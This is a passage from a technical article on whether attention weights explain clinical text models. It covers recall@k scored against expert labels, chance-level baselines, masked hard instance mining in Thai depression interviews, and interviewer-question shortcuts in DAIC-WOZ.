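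The adversarial result is only partly reassuring. Two models can have very different weights, and in both the weights follow the informative vectors, so those vectors apparently sit at different positions in the two models. The weights may therefore be a fair guide to each model's vectors and still direct a reader to different words. Wen and colleagues say that their analysis does not extend back to the input text. It also pools all the documents in a test set by rank, so it can't show whether the ranking is reliable in one patient's record, and they found the order unreliable when the weights were close together.

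Despite these results, attention weights are still used to explain predictions. *AttentionDep* (2025) describes a model that grades the severity of depression and explains its grades by highlighting the most attended words and word pairs. The paper acknowledges that scholars disagree about whether attention weights represent importance, but defends their use because the derivative of the output with respect to a feature is scaled by that feature's weight. This is true, and the same scaling made the averaging encoder look good in Jain and Wallace's table, but the argument leaves out the derivative's other factor, the output score. In texts that the model graded as showing minimal depression, words such as "stereotype" and "disgustingly" still received attention, as one would expect, since the model must distribute attention weight among the words of every text.

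*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits the 2019 findings with helping to shift research on the inner workings of language models from looking at attention patterns to intervening on attention heads and observing what happens to the output. Attention heads are the parallel attention units inside a transformer.

### What each side established

Jain and Wallace showed that a different heat map of attention weights is usually compatible with the same prediction, and that recurrent encoders weaken the link between a weight and the word it is assigned to. They also concluded that standard attention should not count as explanation at all, but this stronger claim rests partly on a search that ignored how models produce their weights. They acknowledged that their comparison measures are not ground truth, and that how strong a correlation should be is a matter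 of judgement.

Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned attention weights are not arbitrary. On most of their tasks, the weights identify words that are useful even to a model with no access to context, while the weights of adversarial models, built to deceive, usually do not. This is evidence about the words and the task, but it doesn't show that a given model made a given prediction because of the words it weighted most. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that this question was still "largely unanswered". They add that their adversarial models should give pause to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention.

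For patients with a positive diabetes prediction, the two pairs of researchers largely agree that the weights are difficult to change without changing the output. On anemia, the evidence favours Jain and Wallace. Serrano and Smith's view that attention weights are a noisy indicator of importance fits both tasks fairly well, since such an indicator will look reliable when a few words determine the prediction and unreliable when the evidence is spread across the text.

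In 2020 Jain and Wallace published a paper with Wiegreffe and Pinter, their former opponents in the dispute, on a different approach. The model first extracts a short passage from the text and then makes its prediction from that passage.

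## How does recall@k score attention against expert-labelled sentences?

Recall@k compares attention weights with the sentences an expert marked as relevant, so it measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The tests in the 2019 dispute instead compared the weights with other quantities computed from the same model. Recall@k comes from research on search engines, where it measures how many of the relevant documents appear near the top of the results.

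*Explainable Depression Detection using Masked Hard Instance Mining* (Prakrankamanant, Watanabe and Chuangsuwanich, 2025) uses recall@k to check a model that rates depression from interviews. An expert labelled every answer in the Thai interviews 1 if it was relevant to depressed mood, the first item on the Hamilton scale for rating depression, and 0 if it was not.

### From labels to a score

Once the labels exist, the analyst runs the model on an interview, sorts the answers by attention weight and takes the k answers with the highest weights. Recall@k is the number of relevant answers among those k, divided by the number of relevant answers in the whole interview:

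Recall@k = (t₁y₁ + t₂y₂ + … + tₙyₙ) / (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ)

Here yᵢ is the expert's label for answer i, and tᵢ is 1 if that answer is among the k most attended and 0 if it isn't.

The k can be a count or a percentage of the text, which matters when texts vary in length. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses a count. Its model ranks the sentences of a hospital record by how likely a clinician is to include their content in the discharge summary, and the paper reports recall@100. The ranking comes from a trained classifier, not from attention weights, but the scoring is the same. The 750 test admissions contain about 446,000 sentences, an average of 595 each. The top 100 sentences are 17 per cent of a record of that length but two thirds of a record with 150 sentences, where a high score is much easier to get.

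Prakrankamanant and colleagues set k as a percentage of the answers, from 10 to 90. This selects the same share of every interview, though a reader has to look at more answers in a long one. Percentages also need a rounding rule, since 10 per cent of 25 answers could mean two or three.

If the expert marked no sentences in an interview, the denominator of recall@k is zero and the analyst has to leave that interview out. Every highlight in such an interview is a false positive by the expert's standard, so the score excludes the interviews in which the model's heat map may be most misleading.

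### Twenty answers, four of them relevant

Suppose an interview has 20 answers and the expert marks four as relevant. Attention ranks those four 1st, 6th, 9th and 15th.

| Share selected | Answers selected | Relevant answers found | Recall | Expected from a random ranking | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 10 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
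| 80% | 16 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The perfect score in the last row is only 1.25 times the 0.80 expected from a random ranking. The 0.25 in the first row is 2.5 times the chance level and half the highest score any ranking could achieve there.

In a random ranking of n answers, each relevant answer has a probability of k/n of landing in the top k. With R relevant answers, the expected number in the top k is R × k/n. Dividing by R gives a chance-level recall of k/n, which is the fraction of answers selected, regardless of how many the expert marked as relevant.

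*A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (2022) derives the same value for a related score, used to test systems that fill in missing entries in databases of facts. It also gives an adjusted version, in which 0 means random and 1 means perfect. A similar adjustment here subtracts the chance level and divides by 1 minus the chance level. This changes the 0.75 at 50 per cent to 0.50 and the 0.25 at 20 per cent to 0.06.

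If a method selects fewer than k per cent of the sentences, a random selection of the same size would also score less than k per cent on average. This applies to some scores from Prakrankamanant and colleagues, who also asked a large language model to pick out the important sentences. At the higher settings it picked fewer than k per cent, and they mark those scores with an asterisk.

Recall@k can't exceed min(1, k/R), where k is the number of answers selected and R is the number that are relevant, because two selected answers can't include four relevant ones. *BEIR* (2021), a benchmark for search systems, gives the example of a query with 500 relevant documents, for which recall@100 can't exceed 0.2. It proposes dividing by k instead of R whenever k is smaller. In the example with four relevant answers, this would raise the score at 10 per cent from 0.25 to 0.50, but the score would then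 be precision, the share of selected answers that are relevant. *BIRCO* (2024), another search benchmark, keeps the ordinary formula and reports the ceiling, which averages 94.3 per cent for recall@20 on its data.

In the hospital records used for testing, about 37 per cent of sentences count as relevant, or 220 in a record of average length. For such a record, the highest possible recall@100 is 0.45, and a random ranking would be expected to score 0.17. A score of 0.40 would therefore be close to the best possible, though a reader who knew neither number would probably think it mediocre.

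### How noisy one interview is

At 10 per cent, the recall for the example interview can only be 0, 0.25 or 0.50. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, give the exact probability that a random selection contains at least one relevant item:

1 − C(n − R, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are 190 ways to choose two answers from 20, and 120 of them include no relevant answer. The other 70 include at least one, so a random ranking would match or beat the score of 0.25 about 37 per cent of the time.

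Larger selections don't help much. With 50 per cent of the answers selected, a random ranking finds at least three of the four relevant ones 29 per cent of the time. With 80 per cent selected, it finds all four 38 per cent of the time, so the perfect score is very weak evidence that attention does better than chance.

Averaging over many interviews reduces the effect of chance. For a random ranking of this interview, recall at 10 per cent has a standard deviation of 0.14. The average over a hundred interviews of the same shape has a standard deviation of only 0.014. A recall of 0.25 is therefore unremarkable in one interview, but an average of 0.25 over a hundred would be far outside what chance produces.

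Repantis and colleagues found an extreme case using a looser criterion, which counts a search as successful if it returns at least one relevant document. In a collection of 11,314 newsgroup posts, where a typical query has about 572 relevant posts, two search systems succeeded every time when they returned 100 results. Picking 100 posts at random would have succeeded about 99 per cent of the time.

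### What the score ignores

Recall@k depends only on the order of the attention weights. Three sentences with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would get the same recall at every k if their weights were 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, even though the heat maps would look quite different. Halving all the scores before the softmax makes the weights more even but doesn't change their ranks.

This matters for attempts to improve explanations by spreading attention more evenly. Prakrankamanant and colleagues designed their training method to do this because a model that attends only to a mention of suicide may miss troubled sleep, which a care provider would also want to know about. They report that the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, rose from 2.41 to 2.50 for depressed mood. More even attention can raise recall@k only if a relevant answer moves above an irrelevant one in the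 ranking, so the rise in entropy alone is not evidence of better agreement with the expert.

Recall also does not penalize highlighting irrelevant answers. When the analyst selects half of the example interview, seven of the ten highlighted answers are irrelevant, but recall is still 0.75. Recall never falls as k grows, and highlighting the whole interview gives a recall of 1.

Each answer counts once, whatever its length, so 10 per cent of the answers could contain 40 per cent of the words. If relevant answers tend to be long, ranking the answers by length would score well without any model. Lin and colleagues checked for this by also ranking sentences by length, position and how often they recur in the record, and their trained model did better than all of these rankings. Comparing attention only with a random ranking would not rule out length as the explanation for a good score.

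Ties are a smaller problem. Suppose the answers ranked 2nd to 6th in the example all had the same weight, and one of those five is relevant. Only one of them fits in the top two, so recall at 10 per cent would be 0.25 or 0.50, depending on which one the software listed first. An analyst can instead report the expected value over all orders, which is 0.30. Ties could occur in real interviews if a patient answers "no" several times and the encoder does no mixing, because identical answers then get identical weights.

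Rounding creates more ties. In *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025) studied search models that compute relevance scores at low numerical precision, which makes many different scores equal. For one model with a softmax output, the best and worst ways of breaking ties gave results 38 points apart, out of 100, on a common ranking metric. In one of their datasets, the relevant items came first in the file, so software that broke ties by file order gave every model the most favourable result. The same could happen with a structured interview if the questions about mood come early and the software breaks ties by position.

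### Averaging interviews or pooling answers

To get one score for many interviews, an analyst can average the recall from each interview or pool the counts. Suppose a second interview has ten answers, of which one is relevant, and attention ranks it first. Recall at 10 per cent is 1.0 for this interview and 0.25 for the longer one, so the average is 0.63. Pooling the counts gives a recall of 0.40, because attention has found two of the five relevant answers.

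Both numbers are valid. Averaging gives every patient equal weight, while pooling gives more weight to patients with many relevant answers, who may be more severely depressed. When k is a percentage, the chance level is 0.10 for both, apart from rounding. When k is fixed at two answers, it is 0.15 for the average and 0.12 for the pooled score.

However, sorting the answers from all interviews into a single list would be a mistake. The weights sum to 1 within each interview, so the average weight is 0.10 in the short interview and 0.05 in the long one. Answers from short interviews would tend to rank higher for that reason alone.

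*BEIR* averages recall@k over queries, and Lin and colleagues average it over admissions. Prakrankamanant and colleagues give the formula for a single interview but don't state how they combined the scores across interviews.

### Precision, precision-recall area and overlap

Precision@k is the share of selected answers that are relevant, so false highlights lower it. Overlap, or intersection over union, is the number of answers that are both selected and relevant, divided by the number that are either. The table gives all three scores for the example, with the values expected from a random ranking in brackets.

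| Share selected | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 (0.10) | 0.50 (0.20) | 0.20 (0.08) |
| 20% | 0.25 (0.20) | 0.25 (0.20) | 0.14 (0.12) |
| 50% | 0.75 (0.50) | 0.30 (0.20) | 0.27 (0.17) |
| 80% | 1.00 (0.80) | 0.25 (0.20) | 0.25 (0.19) |

*Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk, 2025) shows that the expected precision of a random ranking equals the share of items that are relevant, at every k. That share varies widely between datasets. Experts highlighted about 4 per cent of the words in the cancer pathology reports used in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025). A precision of 0.20 would be five times the chance level in those reports, but equal to it in the example.

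Within one interview, recall divides the number of hits by the number of expert-marked sentences, while precision divides the same hits by the number of highlighted sentences. Both are 2.5 times their chance level at 10 per cent and 1.5 times at 50 per cent. Reporting precision as well lets a clinician see how much of the highlighted text will be useful.

*An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) reports both recall and precision for medical coding. It scores tokens (words or pieces of words) against the evidence that annotators marked for each code. A standard model's attention weights had a recall@5 of 40.3 per cent and a precision@5 of 28.8 per cent. Random scores reached only 0.2 and 0.1 per cent, because five tokens are a tiny part of a discharge summary. A recall of 40 per cent is therefore a strong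 result in this task, but it would be worse than chance if half of the answers in an interview were selected.

The area under the precision-recall curve avoids the choice of k by summarising the whole ranking. A common way to compute it is average precision, which takes the precision at the rank of each relevant item and averages the results. In the example, these are 1/1, 2/6, 3/9 and 4/15, and their average is 0.48. One might expect a random ranking to score 0.20, the share of relevant answers, but Manzhos and colleagues show that the expected value is higher. For a full ranking of n items it is

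((R − 1) + (n − R)·H/n) / (n − 1)

where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. This comes to 0.31 for the example, so attention's lead over chance is smaller than it first appears.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text models, reports the area under the precision-recall curve for both attention and random scores. On a set of commonsense questions, the area was 0.606 for attention and 0.594 for random scores. On articles about clinical trials, it was 0.506 for attention and 0.014 for random scores, so attention beat random by much more there despite its lower score. On a fact-checking dataset, attention did slightly worse than random, at 0.235 against 0.244.

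The area also depends on the software used to compute it. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, ran ten tools on the same predictions of cell types and got six different areas, from 0.416 to 0.684. Much of the difference comes from how a tool connects the points of the curve, especially when scores tie. Even without ties, joining the example's points with straight lines gives an area of 0.45 instead of 0.48.

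Overlap is most useful when experts mark phrases rather than whole sentences. DeYoung and colleagues compute it for each highlighted span and count the span as a match if its overlap with a marked span is above 0.5. With whole answers, the overlap is either 1 or 0, so the threshold makes no difference. But if the expert marked five words in a twelve-word answer and the model highlights all twelve, the overlap is 5/12, or 0.42, and the highlight counts as a miss even though a reader would have found the phrase.

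### What to report with the score

A recall@k score is hard to interpret without the number of sentences in each text and the share that the experts marked, because these determine the score expected by chance and the highest possible score. A report should give both at every k, along with precision. Small values of k matter most, because few clinicians will read highlights that cover 80 per cent of an interview. The report should also state the rounding rule, how it handles ties and texts without relevant sentences, and whether the score is averaged over texts or pooled. If it includes the area under the precision-recall curve, it should name the software and version used, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

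Uncertainty comes from both the sample of admissions and the training run. Lin and colleagues compute their confidence intervals by resampling whole admissions rather than single sentences. This is right because sentences from the same patient are not independent. Edin and colleagues trained each model from ten random starting points, and recall@5 for the standard model's attention weights had a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points across those runs. A three-point gain from a single training run would therefore be weak evidence of a real improvement.

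The labels need to be checked too. In the study by Lin and colleagues, two clinicians agreed on 300 sentences with a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The labels used for scoring came from a language model, GPT-5-mini, whose kappas with the two clinicians were only 0.45 and 0.41. If two experts label the same interviews, an analyst can score one expert's selections against the other's labels, which gives a more realistic target for attention than a recall of 1.

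## What did the test find in depression interviews?

In the depression interviews that Prakrankamanant and colleagues studied, ranking answers by a standard model's attention weights identified the ones an expert had marked as relevant only slightly better than a random ranking would. Selecting the top 10 per cent of answers gave a recall of 0.13, compared with 0.10 expected by chance. A change to the model's training raised recall to 0.17.

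Prakrankamanant and colleagues found that a model trained on few interviews tends to concentrate its attention on a small part of each one. The change, called masked hard instance mining, was meant to correct this. It comes from cancer pathology and hides some of the most attended parts of the input during training, so that the model has to learn from the other parts.

### The Thai and English interviews

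The Thai-Maywe dataset covers 84 patients who had a psychiatric evaluation for depression through a mobile application. *An Application for Mental Health Monitoring Using Facial, Voice, and Questionnaire Information* (Boonvitchaikul, Cheetanom and colleagues, 2023) describes the prototype, in which an animated avatar asks people about their well-being. Each patient was rated on the 17 items of the Hamilton scale, which add up to an overall score. The expert labelled relevance only for the depressed-mood item, which runs from 0 to 4, so there is no recall score for the other 16 items or the overall score.

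The second dataset, DAIC-WOZ, has 189 interviews in English and no relevance labels. A virtual interviewer called Ellie asks questions that two clinicians in another room choose during the conversation. In *Automatic depression severity assessment with deep learning using parameter-efficient tuning*, Lau, Zhu and Chan (2023) write that an interview usually starts with background and hobbies, moves on to sleep, mood and any history of depression, and ends with some easy questions. Before the interview, each person filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire with eight items scored from 0 to 3. Prakrankamanant and colleagues predicted the second item, on feeling depressed and hopeless, for 143 of the interviews.

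Both sets of transcripts came from speech recognition, and nobody corrected them. The Thai data are also very small for training a neural network. In each of five rounds, Prakrankamanant and colleagues trained the model on about 50 patients, chose its settings using about 17 others, and tested it on the remaining 17.

### Two encoders, a recurrent layer and attention

The base model is Lau and colleagues' dual encoder, which splits an interview into question-answer pairs and encodes each pair with two encoders. The first is a pretrained language model with a small set of extra vectors. Lau and colleagues trained these vectors on depression interviews but froze the language model's own parameters, because retraining even one of its layers would mean fitting about seven million parameters to 107 interviews. The second is a general-purpose sentence encoder, which they used unchanged.

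The model averages the two vectors for each pair, and a recurrent layer then processes the pairs in both directions. Attention pooling combines that layer's outputs into one vector for the interview, and a linear layer turns that vector into a severity score. For the Thai interviews, Prakrankamanant and colleagues replaced the encoders with ones trained on Thai.

Because the encoder is recurrent, each answer's vector includes information from the answers around it, and the vector also includes the interviewer's question. Each answer's contribution to the prediction would be easy to calculate because the output is linear, but Prakrankamanant and colleagues ranked the answers only by attention weight.

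The models use multiple instance learning, which treats an interview as a bag of answers with one label, the rating for the whole interview. Individual answers have no severity labels. This method suits pathology well, because one cancerous patch makes the whole slide cancerous. It suits depression less well, since one sad answer doesn't make a person depressed, and a severity rating depends on more than whether a sign occurs.

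### How the masking works

Prakrankamanant and colleagues first train a dual encoder in the usual way and keep its attention weights. They then train a new dual encoder on the same interviews with some answers masked. They mask t answers drawn at random from the 2t with the highest attention weights in the first model, and b more drawn at random from those with lower weights.

Suppose an interview has 20 answers, t is 3 and b is 2. The second model then cannot attend to three of the six most attended answers and two of the other fourteen, so it must distribute its attention over the remaining 15. When it rates a new patient, it uses the complete interview.

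Tang, Huang and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Multiple Instance Learning Framework with Masked Hard Instance Mining for Whole Slide* to make classifiers more accurate rather than to improve explanations. They reasoned that the patches of a slide that receive the most attention are the easy ones, and that a model learns a sharper boundary between classes from harder ones. In their version, the first model (the teacher) keeps changing because its parameters follow a running average of the second model's. The depression study instead uses a first model that has already been trained.

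Masking only half of the top candidates is a precaution. A later paper, *Multiple Instance Learning Framework with Masked Hard Instance Mining for Gigapixel Histopathology* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), explains that masking all of them could remove every distinctive feature early in training. The risk should be greater with interviews, because a patient may mention low mood only once. If the mask covers that answer, the second model has to learn a high rating from answers about food and work. The slides in the paper's main datasets average between 8,000 and 14,000 patches, so other cancerous patches will often remain visible.

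The mask may also fail to hide an answer completely. Prakrankamanant and colleagues apply it in the attention layer, after the recurrent layer, so the vectors of neighbouring answers can still contain information from the masked one. A model trained this way could learn to attend to the neighbours of an informative answer instead of the answer itself, which would make its heat map worse. Judging by the recall scores, this probably didn't happen on a large scale.

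### Recall beside the chance level

Prakrankamanant and colleagues compare their methods only with one another. The chance column in this table and the comparison of the scores with chance do not come from their paper.

| Share of answers selected | Chance | Dual encoder | Dual encoder with masking | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
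| 50% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.36* |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.36* |

*The language model selected fewer answers than the stated share.

The ordinary dual encoder is never more than 0.05 above chance. Even a score of 0.93 is only slightly better than the 0.90 a random ranking would get. Masking raises the lead over chance to between 0.05 and 0.12. This is an improvement if it holds up, but a clinician who read the top-ranked tenth of an interview would still miss 83 per cent of the relevant answers, a score of 0.17. Some of those misses may be unavoidable, but one can't tell how close 0.17 is to the best possible score without knowing how many answers the expert marked.

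Subtracting each score from the next shows where in the ranking the relevant answers are. With masking, the first tenth contains 17 per cent of them, but the second tenth contains only 10 per cent, the same as chance. The least attended fifth contains 10 per cent of the relevant answers instead of the expected 20, so the weights are more useful for finding answers a reader can skip than for choosing which to highlight.

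The paper reports no error bars for recall, so the sampling error has to be guessed. Suppose every interview had 20 answers, four of them relevant. For a random ranking, average recall at 10 per cent over 84 such interviews would have a standard deviation of 0.015. The ordinary model's lead of 0.03 would then be two standard deviations, and the masked model's lead of 0.07 would be nearly five. If the average covers only one test group of 17 patients, the standard deviation is 0.033. The ordinary model's lead is then less than one standard deviation, and the masked model's is about two.

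Neither estimate accounts for differences between training runs. In Edin and colleagues' medical-coding models, those differences were larger than the four points that masking adds at the 10 per cent setting. Rounding could also matter, because in an interview of 25 answers, rounding 2.5 up to three would raise the chance level to 0.12, almost as high as the ordinary model's score.

Prakrankamanant and colleagues don't specify their method of averaging or how they handled any interview in which the expert marked nothing. They describe the labels as one expert's work and report no measure of agreement with a second expert. Ranking the answers by length would have been a harder baseline to beat than chance, but they didn't report that comparison.

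The language model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025 that newer models have since overtaken. Prakrankamanant and colleagues put all the training interviews into its prompt as examples and asked it to point out the important sentences. It had the best recall at 10 per cent, but its recall then levelled off because its lists were short. Its recall of 0.35 at 50 per cent is hard to interpret. The lists were probably already too short at that point, and the asterisk that should mark this is missing. Otherwise, the model selected half of the answers and did much worse than chance.

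### Prediction errors

Prakrankamanant and colleagues report two kinds of error. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the predicted and the actual rating, and the root mean square error (RMSE) gives large misses more weight. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over the five rounds of training and testing. The single encoder is a simpler model from *Towards automatic text-based estimation of depression through symptom prediction* (Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias, 2023). Here it has the same design as the dual encoder but uses only the sentence encoder.

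| Model | Depressed mood, RMSE | Depressed mood, MAE | Overall score, RMSE | Overall score, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual encoder | 0.54 ± 0.28 | 0.37 ± 0.19 | 3.54 ± 1.00 | 2.47 ± 0.76 |
| Dual encoder with masking | 0.48 ± 0.28 | 0.33 ± 0.19 | 3.15 ± 0.83 | 2.52 ± 0.60 |
| Single encoder | 0.58 ± 0.21 | 0.44 ± 0.20 | 3.56 ± 1.08 | 2.73 ± 0.94 |
| Single encoder with masking | 0.57 ± 0.21 | 0.40 ± 0.18 | 3.40 ± 0.32 | 2.56 ± 0.81 |
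| Prompted language model | 1.08 ± 0.29 | 0.65 ± 0.11 | 6.34 ± 0.15 | 4.42 ± 1.02 |

In their abstract, Prakrankamanant and colleagues write that masking "significantly improves" both accuracy and explainability, but they report no significance test. For depressed mood, masking lowers the dual encoder's RMSE by 0.06, while the standard deviation across rounds is 0.28. Some groups of patients are probably harder than others for any model to rate, so the errors could vary this much between rounds even if masking helped a little in every one. The errors for each round would show whether it did, but the paper gives only the averages.

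They also say that both models improved on both measures, which is true in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is the dual encoder's MAE on the overall score, which rose from 2.47 to 2.52 while its RMSE fell. Masking seems to have reduced a few large errors there but made the typical prediction slightly worse.

The language model's top-ranked sentences matched the expert's best, but its patient ratings had by far the largest errors, about twice the dual encoder's on depressed mood. A method can evidently find the sentences an expert would mark and still rate the patient inaccurately.

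The entropy figures only partly fit the original diagnosis. If Prakrankamanant and colleagues used natural logarithms, the ordinary dual encoder's entropy of 2.41 on depressed mood is equivalent to an even spread over 11 answers, which is not an especially narrow focus. Masking raises that only slightly, to 12. Masking had a much larger effect on the overall score, from the equivalent of 9 answers to 17, but there are no expert labels for that score. The single encoder spreads its attention over the equivalent of 15 answers even without masking, yet it predicts depressed mood less accurately than either dual encoder, so more even attention doesn't reliably go with better predictions here.

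### The three most attended answers

For one Thai interview, Prakrankamanant and colleagues list the three answers that each method ranked highest.

| Method | What the patient talks about in the top three answers |
|---|---|
| Dual encoder | Normal eating; trouble using the app; a terrible feeling at the weekend |
| Dual encoder with masking | Not wanting to meet people; occasional sadness; writing as a way to relieve stress |
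| Single encoder | Not wanting to meet people; writing as a way to relieve stress; no more thoughts of self-harm |
| Single encoder with masking | Worry and sleeplessness; stress about not sleeping; not wanting to meet people |
| Prompted language model | Some worry about money; eating out and travelling to relieve stress; occasional sadness |

The masked dual encoder's choices look much better than the ordinary dual encoder's, more so than a rise in recall from 0.13 to 0.17 would suggest. But this is a single interview, and the paper doesn't explain how it was chosen. The single encoder also picked sensible answers without masking, two of them the same as the masked dual encoder's. The paper doesn't report recall for the single encoder, so we can't tell whether the simpler model does as well in general.

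"I eat normally" would be a good reason for a low depression rating, but it looks like a mistake in a list of reasons for depression. The paper doesn't give this patient's score, so we can't tell which rating it was meant to support. The answer about the app is harder to justify.

The two answers about sleep raise a different problem. Prakrankamanant and colleagues use troubled sleep as their example of what attention should pick out, but the expert's labels concern depressed mood, and the Hamilton scale rates insomnia under separate items. An expert who kept strictly to the depressed mood item would mark the answers about sleep as irrelevant. A model that highlighted them would then have lower recall, even though its designers wanted it to highlight them.

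### Removing the most attended answers

Prakrankamanant and colleagues had no labels for the overall score, so they used input dropping. They removed increasing numbers of the top-ranked answers and plotted the prediction error. They ranked the answers by the ordinary dual encoder's attention, by the masked dual encoder's attention, or at random. The error rose most when they used the masked model's attention, and they conclude from this that the masked model is better at identifying important sentences.

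On DAIC-WOZ, they report a similar result for the item on feeling depressed and hopeless. Masking made little difference to accuracy, with an RMSE of 0.717 with masking and 0.733 without. They measured this on a held-out fifth of the training interviews, fewer than 30 people. It isn't clear whether they also used these interviews to choose how many answers to mask, which would favour the masked model.

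Unlike recall@k, input dropping bears on faithfulness, although it measures a rise in error, which is not quite the same as a change in the prediction. The paper doesn't apply both tests to any one model. The recall scores come from models that predict depressed mood from Thai interviews, while the dropping curves come from models that predict the overall score from the same interviews or a questionnaire item from English ones. The results therefore don't show that masking makes the same model's attention both more plausible and more faithful.

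Prakrankamanant and colleagues acknowledge that their model is prone to false positives when an interview contains a single highly relevant sentence. They suspect this happens because the model treats the interview as a bag of answers. Masking should have reduced this kind of overreliance on one sentence. If the expert marked only that sentence and the model ranked it first, recall@k would be 1 for every k, even though the patient's rating was wrong.

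### Later work on masking and on DAIC-WOZ

Nobody appears to have repeated the recall test on the Thai labels. Tang and colleagues, who invented the masking method, wrote in 2023 that attention scores indicate how much each patch contributes to the classification. By 2025 they had changed their minds, writing that a score does not explicitly show this contribution and that highly attended patches may matter little to the diagnosis.

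Tang and colleagues now multiply each patch's vector by its attention weight, run the classifier on the result and mask the patches with the highest probabilities. Apart from the conversion to a probability, this is much the same calculation as the one for contributions in the three-sentence example. On slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, a simple attention model had an AUC of 0.916, which the original masking raised to 0.923 and the new version to 0.928. These differences are small compared with the spread of about 0.02 between rounds, and Tang and colleagues changed other parts of the method at the same time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new score. Still, the depression study presents attention weights as its explanation, while the inventors of its training method no longer use those weights alone even to decide which patches to mask.

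For DAIC-WOZ, Vyalla and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate model to find which nearby utterances led a patient to express a symptom, then checked how often a labelled cause was among the top-ranked candidates. Attention weights could be evaluated with the same ranking metrics, since sorting the weights gives a ranking, although they write that this isn't possible. In their best configuration, which considers three utterances on either side, a labelled cause was among the top five 99.0 per cent of the time. With only six candidates, a random ranking would achieve 83 per cent if there were one labelled cause. The top-ranked candidate was a labelled cause 46.1 per cent of the time, which is more impressive against 17 per cent by chance. (The text of the paper gives 55.6 per cent for what seems to be the same experiment.) These rankings explain why a symptom came up in the conversation,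 but not why a model rated the patient as depressed.

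## What can agreement with experts not show?

Masking raised recall in the Thai interviews from 0.13 to 0.17, but even a recall of 1.0 wouldn't have shown that the highlights were faithful, meaning that the model used the answers it highlighted. The expert's labels record only what a person would use to judge the patient.

For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against testing faithfulness with human labels. They argue that people can't say which sentences a model relied on, because anyone who understood the model that well wouldn't need an explanation. Labels also reflect what a model should do, but an explanation has to work for wrong predictions too. If a model rates a healthy person as severely depressed, a faithful explanation would identify whatever caused the error, which an expert would have no reason to mark.

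*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that the knowledge behind expert labels is independent of the model. If a developer replaces the model with one that reaches its predictions differently, the labels stay the same even though the faithful explanation changes.

### Four combinations of recall and faithfulness

An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful whether its recall is high or low. The examples in the table are invented.

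| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **High recall** | A coding model assigns hypertension because of the words "severe hypertension" and highlights them. The coder marked the same words. | A depression model relies on the interviewer's question about therapy, but the heat map highlights the patient's answers about hopelessness. The expert marked those answers. |
| **Low recall** | The same depression model relies on the question about therapy, and the heat map highlights it. The expert marked only the answers about hopelessness. | A mortality model relies on "intubated", which the expert marked, but the heat map highlights "of" and "with". |

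A developer who wants to know how the model works needs to distinguish the columns of this table, but recall distinguishes only the rows. In the two depression examples, the same model makes the same prediction, and only the heat map differs. The false heat map has higher recall, so a developer who used recall to choose between explanation methods would pick the wrong one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter give another example of a faithful explanation that no expert would accept. A system forecasts rain and gives the explanation that the god of thunder is angry. If the forecast is based on this, the designer needs to know so that they can correct the system.

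### The interviewer's questions in DAIC-WOZ

The depression model in the table resembles real ones. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could detect depression without reading anything the participant said. They trained two kinds of model, each once on only the participants' words and once on only the words of Ellie, the virtual interviewer. One was a Longformer, a transformer designed for long documents. The other was a graph network, which links words and interviews and estimates how strongly each word indicates depression. They trained on 107 interviews and evaluated on 35, of which 12 were with depressed people.

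Ellie's prompts come from a fixed set of 191 and contained only 232 different words in the training interviews, against 5,858 for the participants. Both models still did better on Ellie's words than on the participants'. The Longformer scored 0.84 against 0.72, and the graph network scored 0.88 against 0.85. These scores average the F1 for depressed people with the F1 for everyone else, so a model that classified nobody as depressed would get 0.40. Burdisso and colleagues then combined the graph network for Ellie's words with the one for the participants' words, classifying a person as depressed only if both networks did. The combination scored 0.90, the highest score from text alone on this dataset at the time.

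Most of the signal came late in the interview. A Longformer trained on the second half of Ellie's prompts did as well as one trained on all of them, while one trained on the first half scored only 0.60. The words that the graph network associated with depression clustered after the midpoint, where Ellie asks about past mental health problems. In one interview they appeared in only four questions. The network did not use the question "Have you been diagnosed with depression?", which Ellie may ask anyone. But a "yes" leads to follow-up questions about therapy, and those reveal the answer.

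Although an earlier diagnosis is good evidence of depression and a clinician would take it seriously too, the cue depends on how this interviewer follows up. A model that relies on this cue has learned little about how depressed people talk and could fail in a clinic where everyone gets the same questions.

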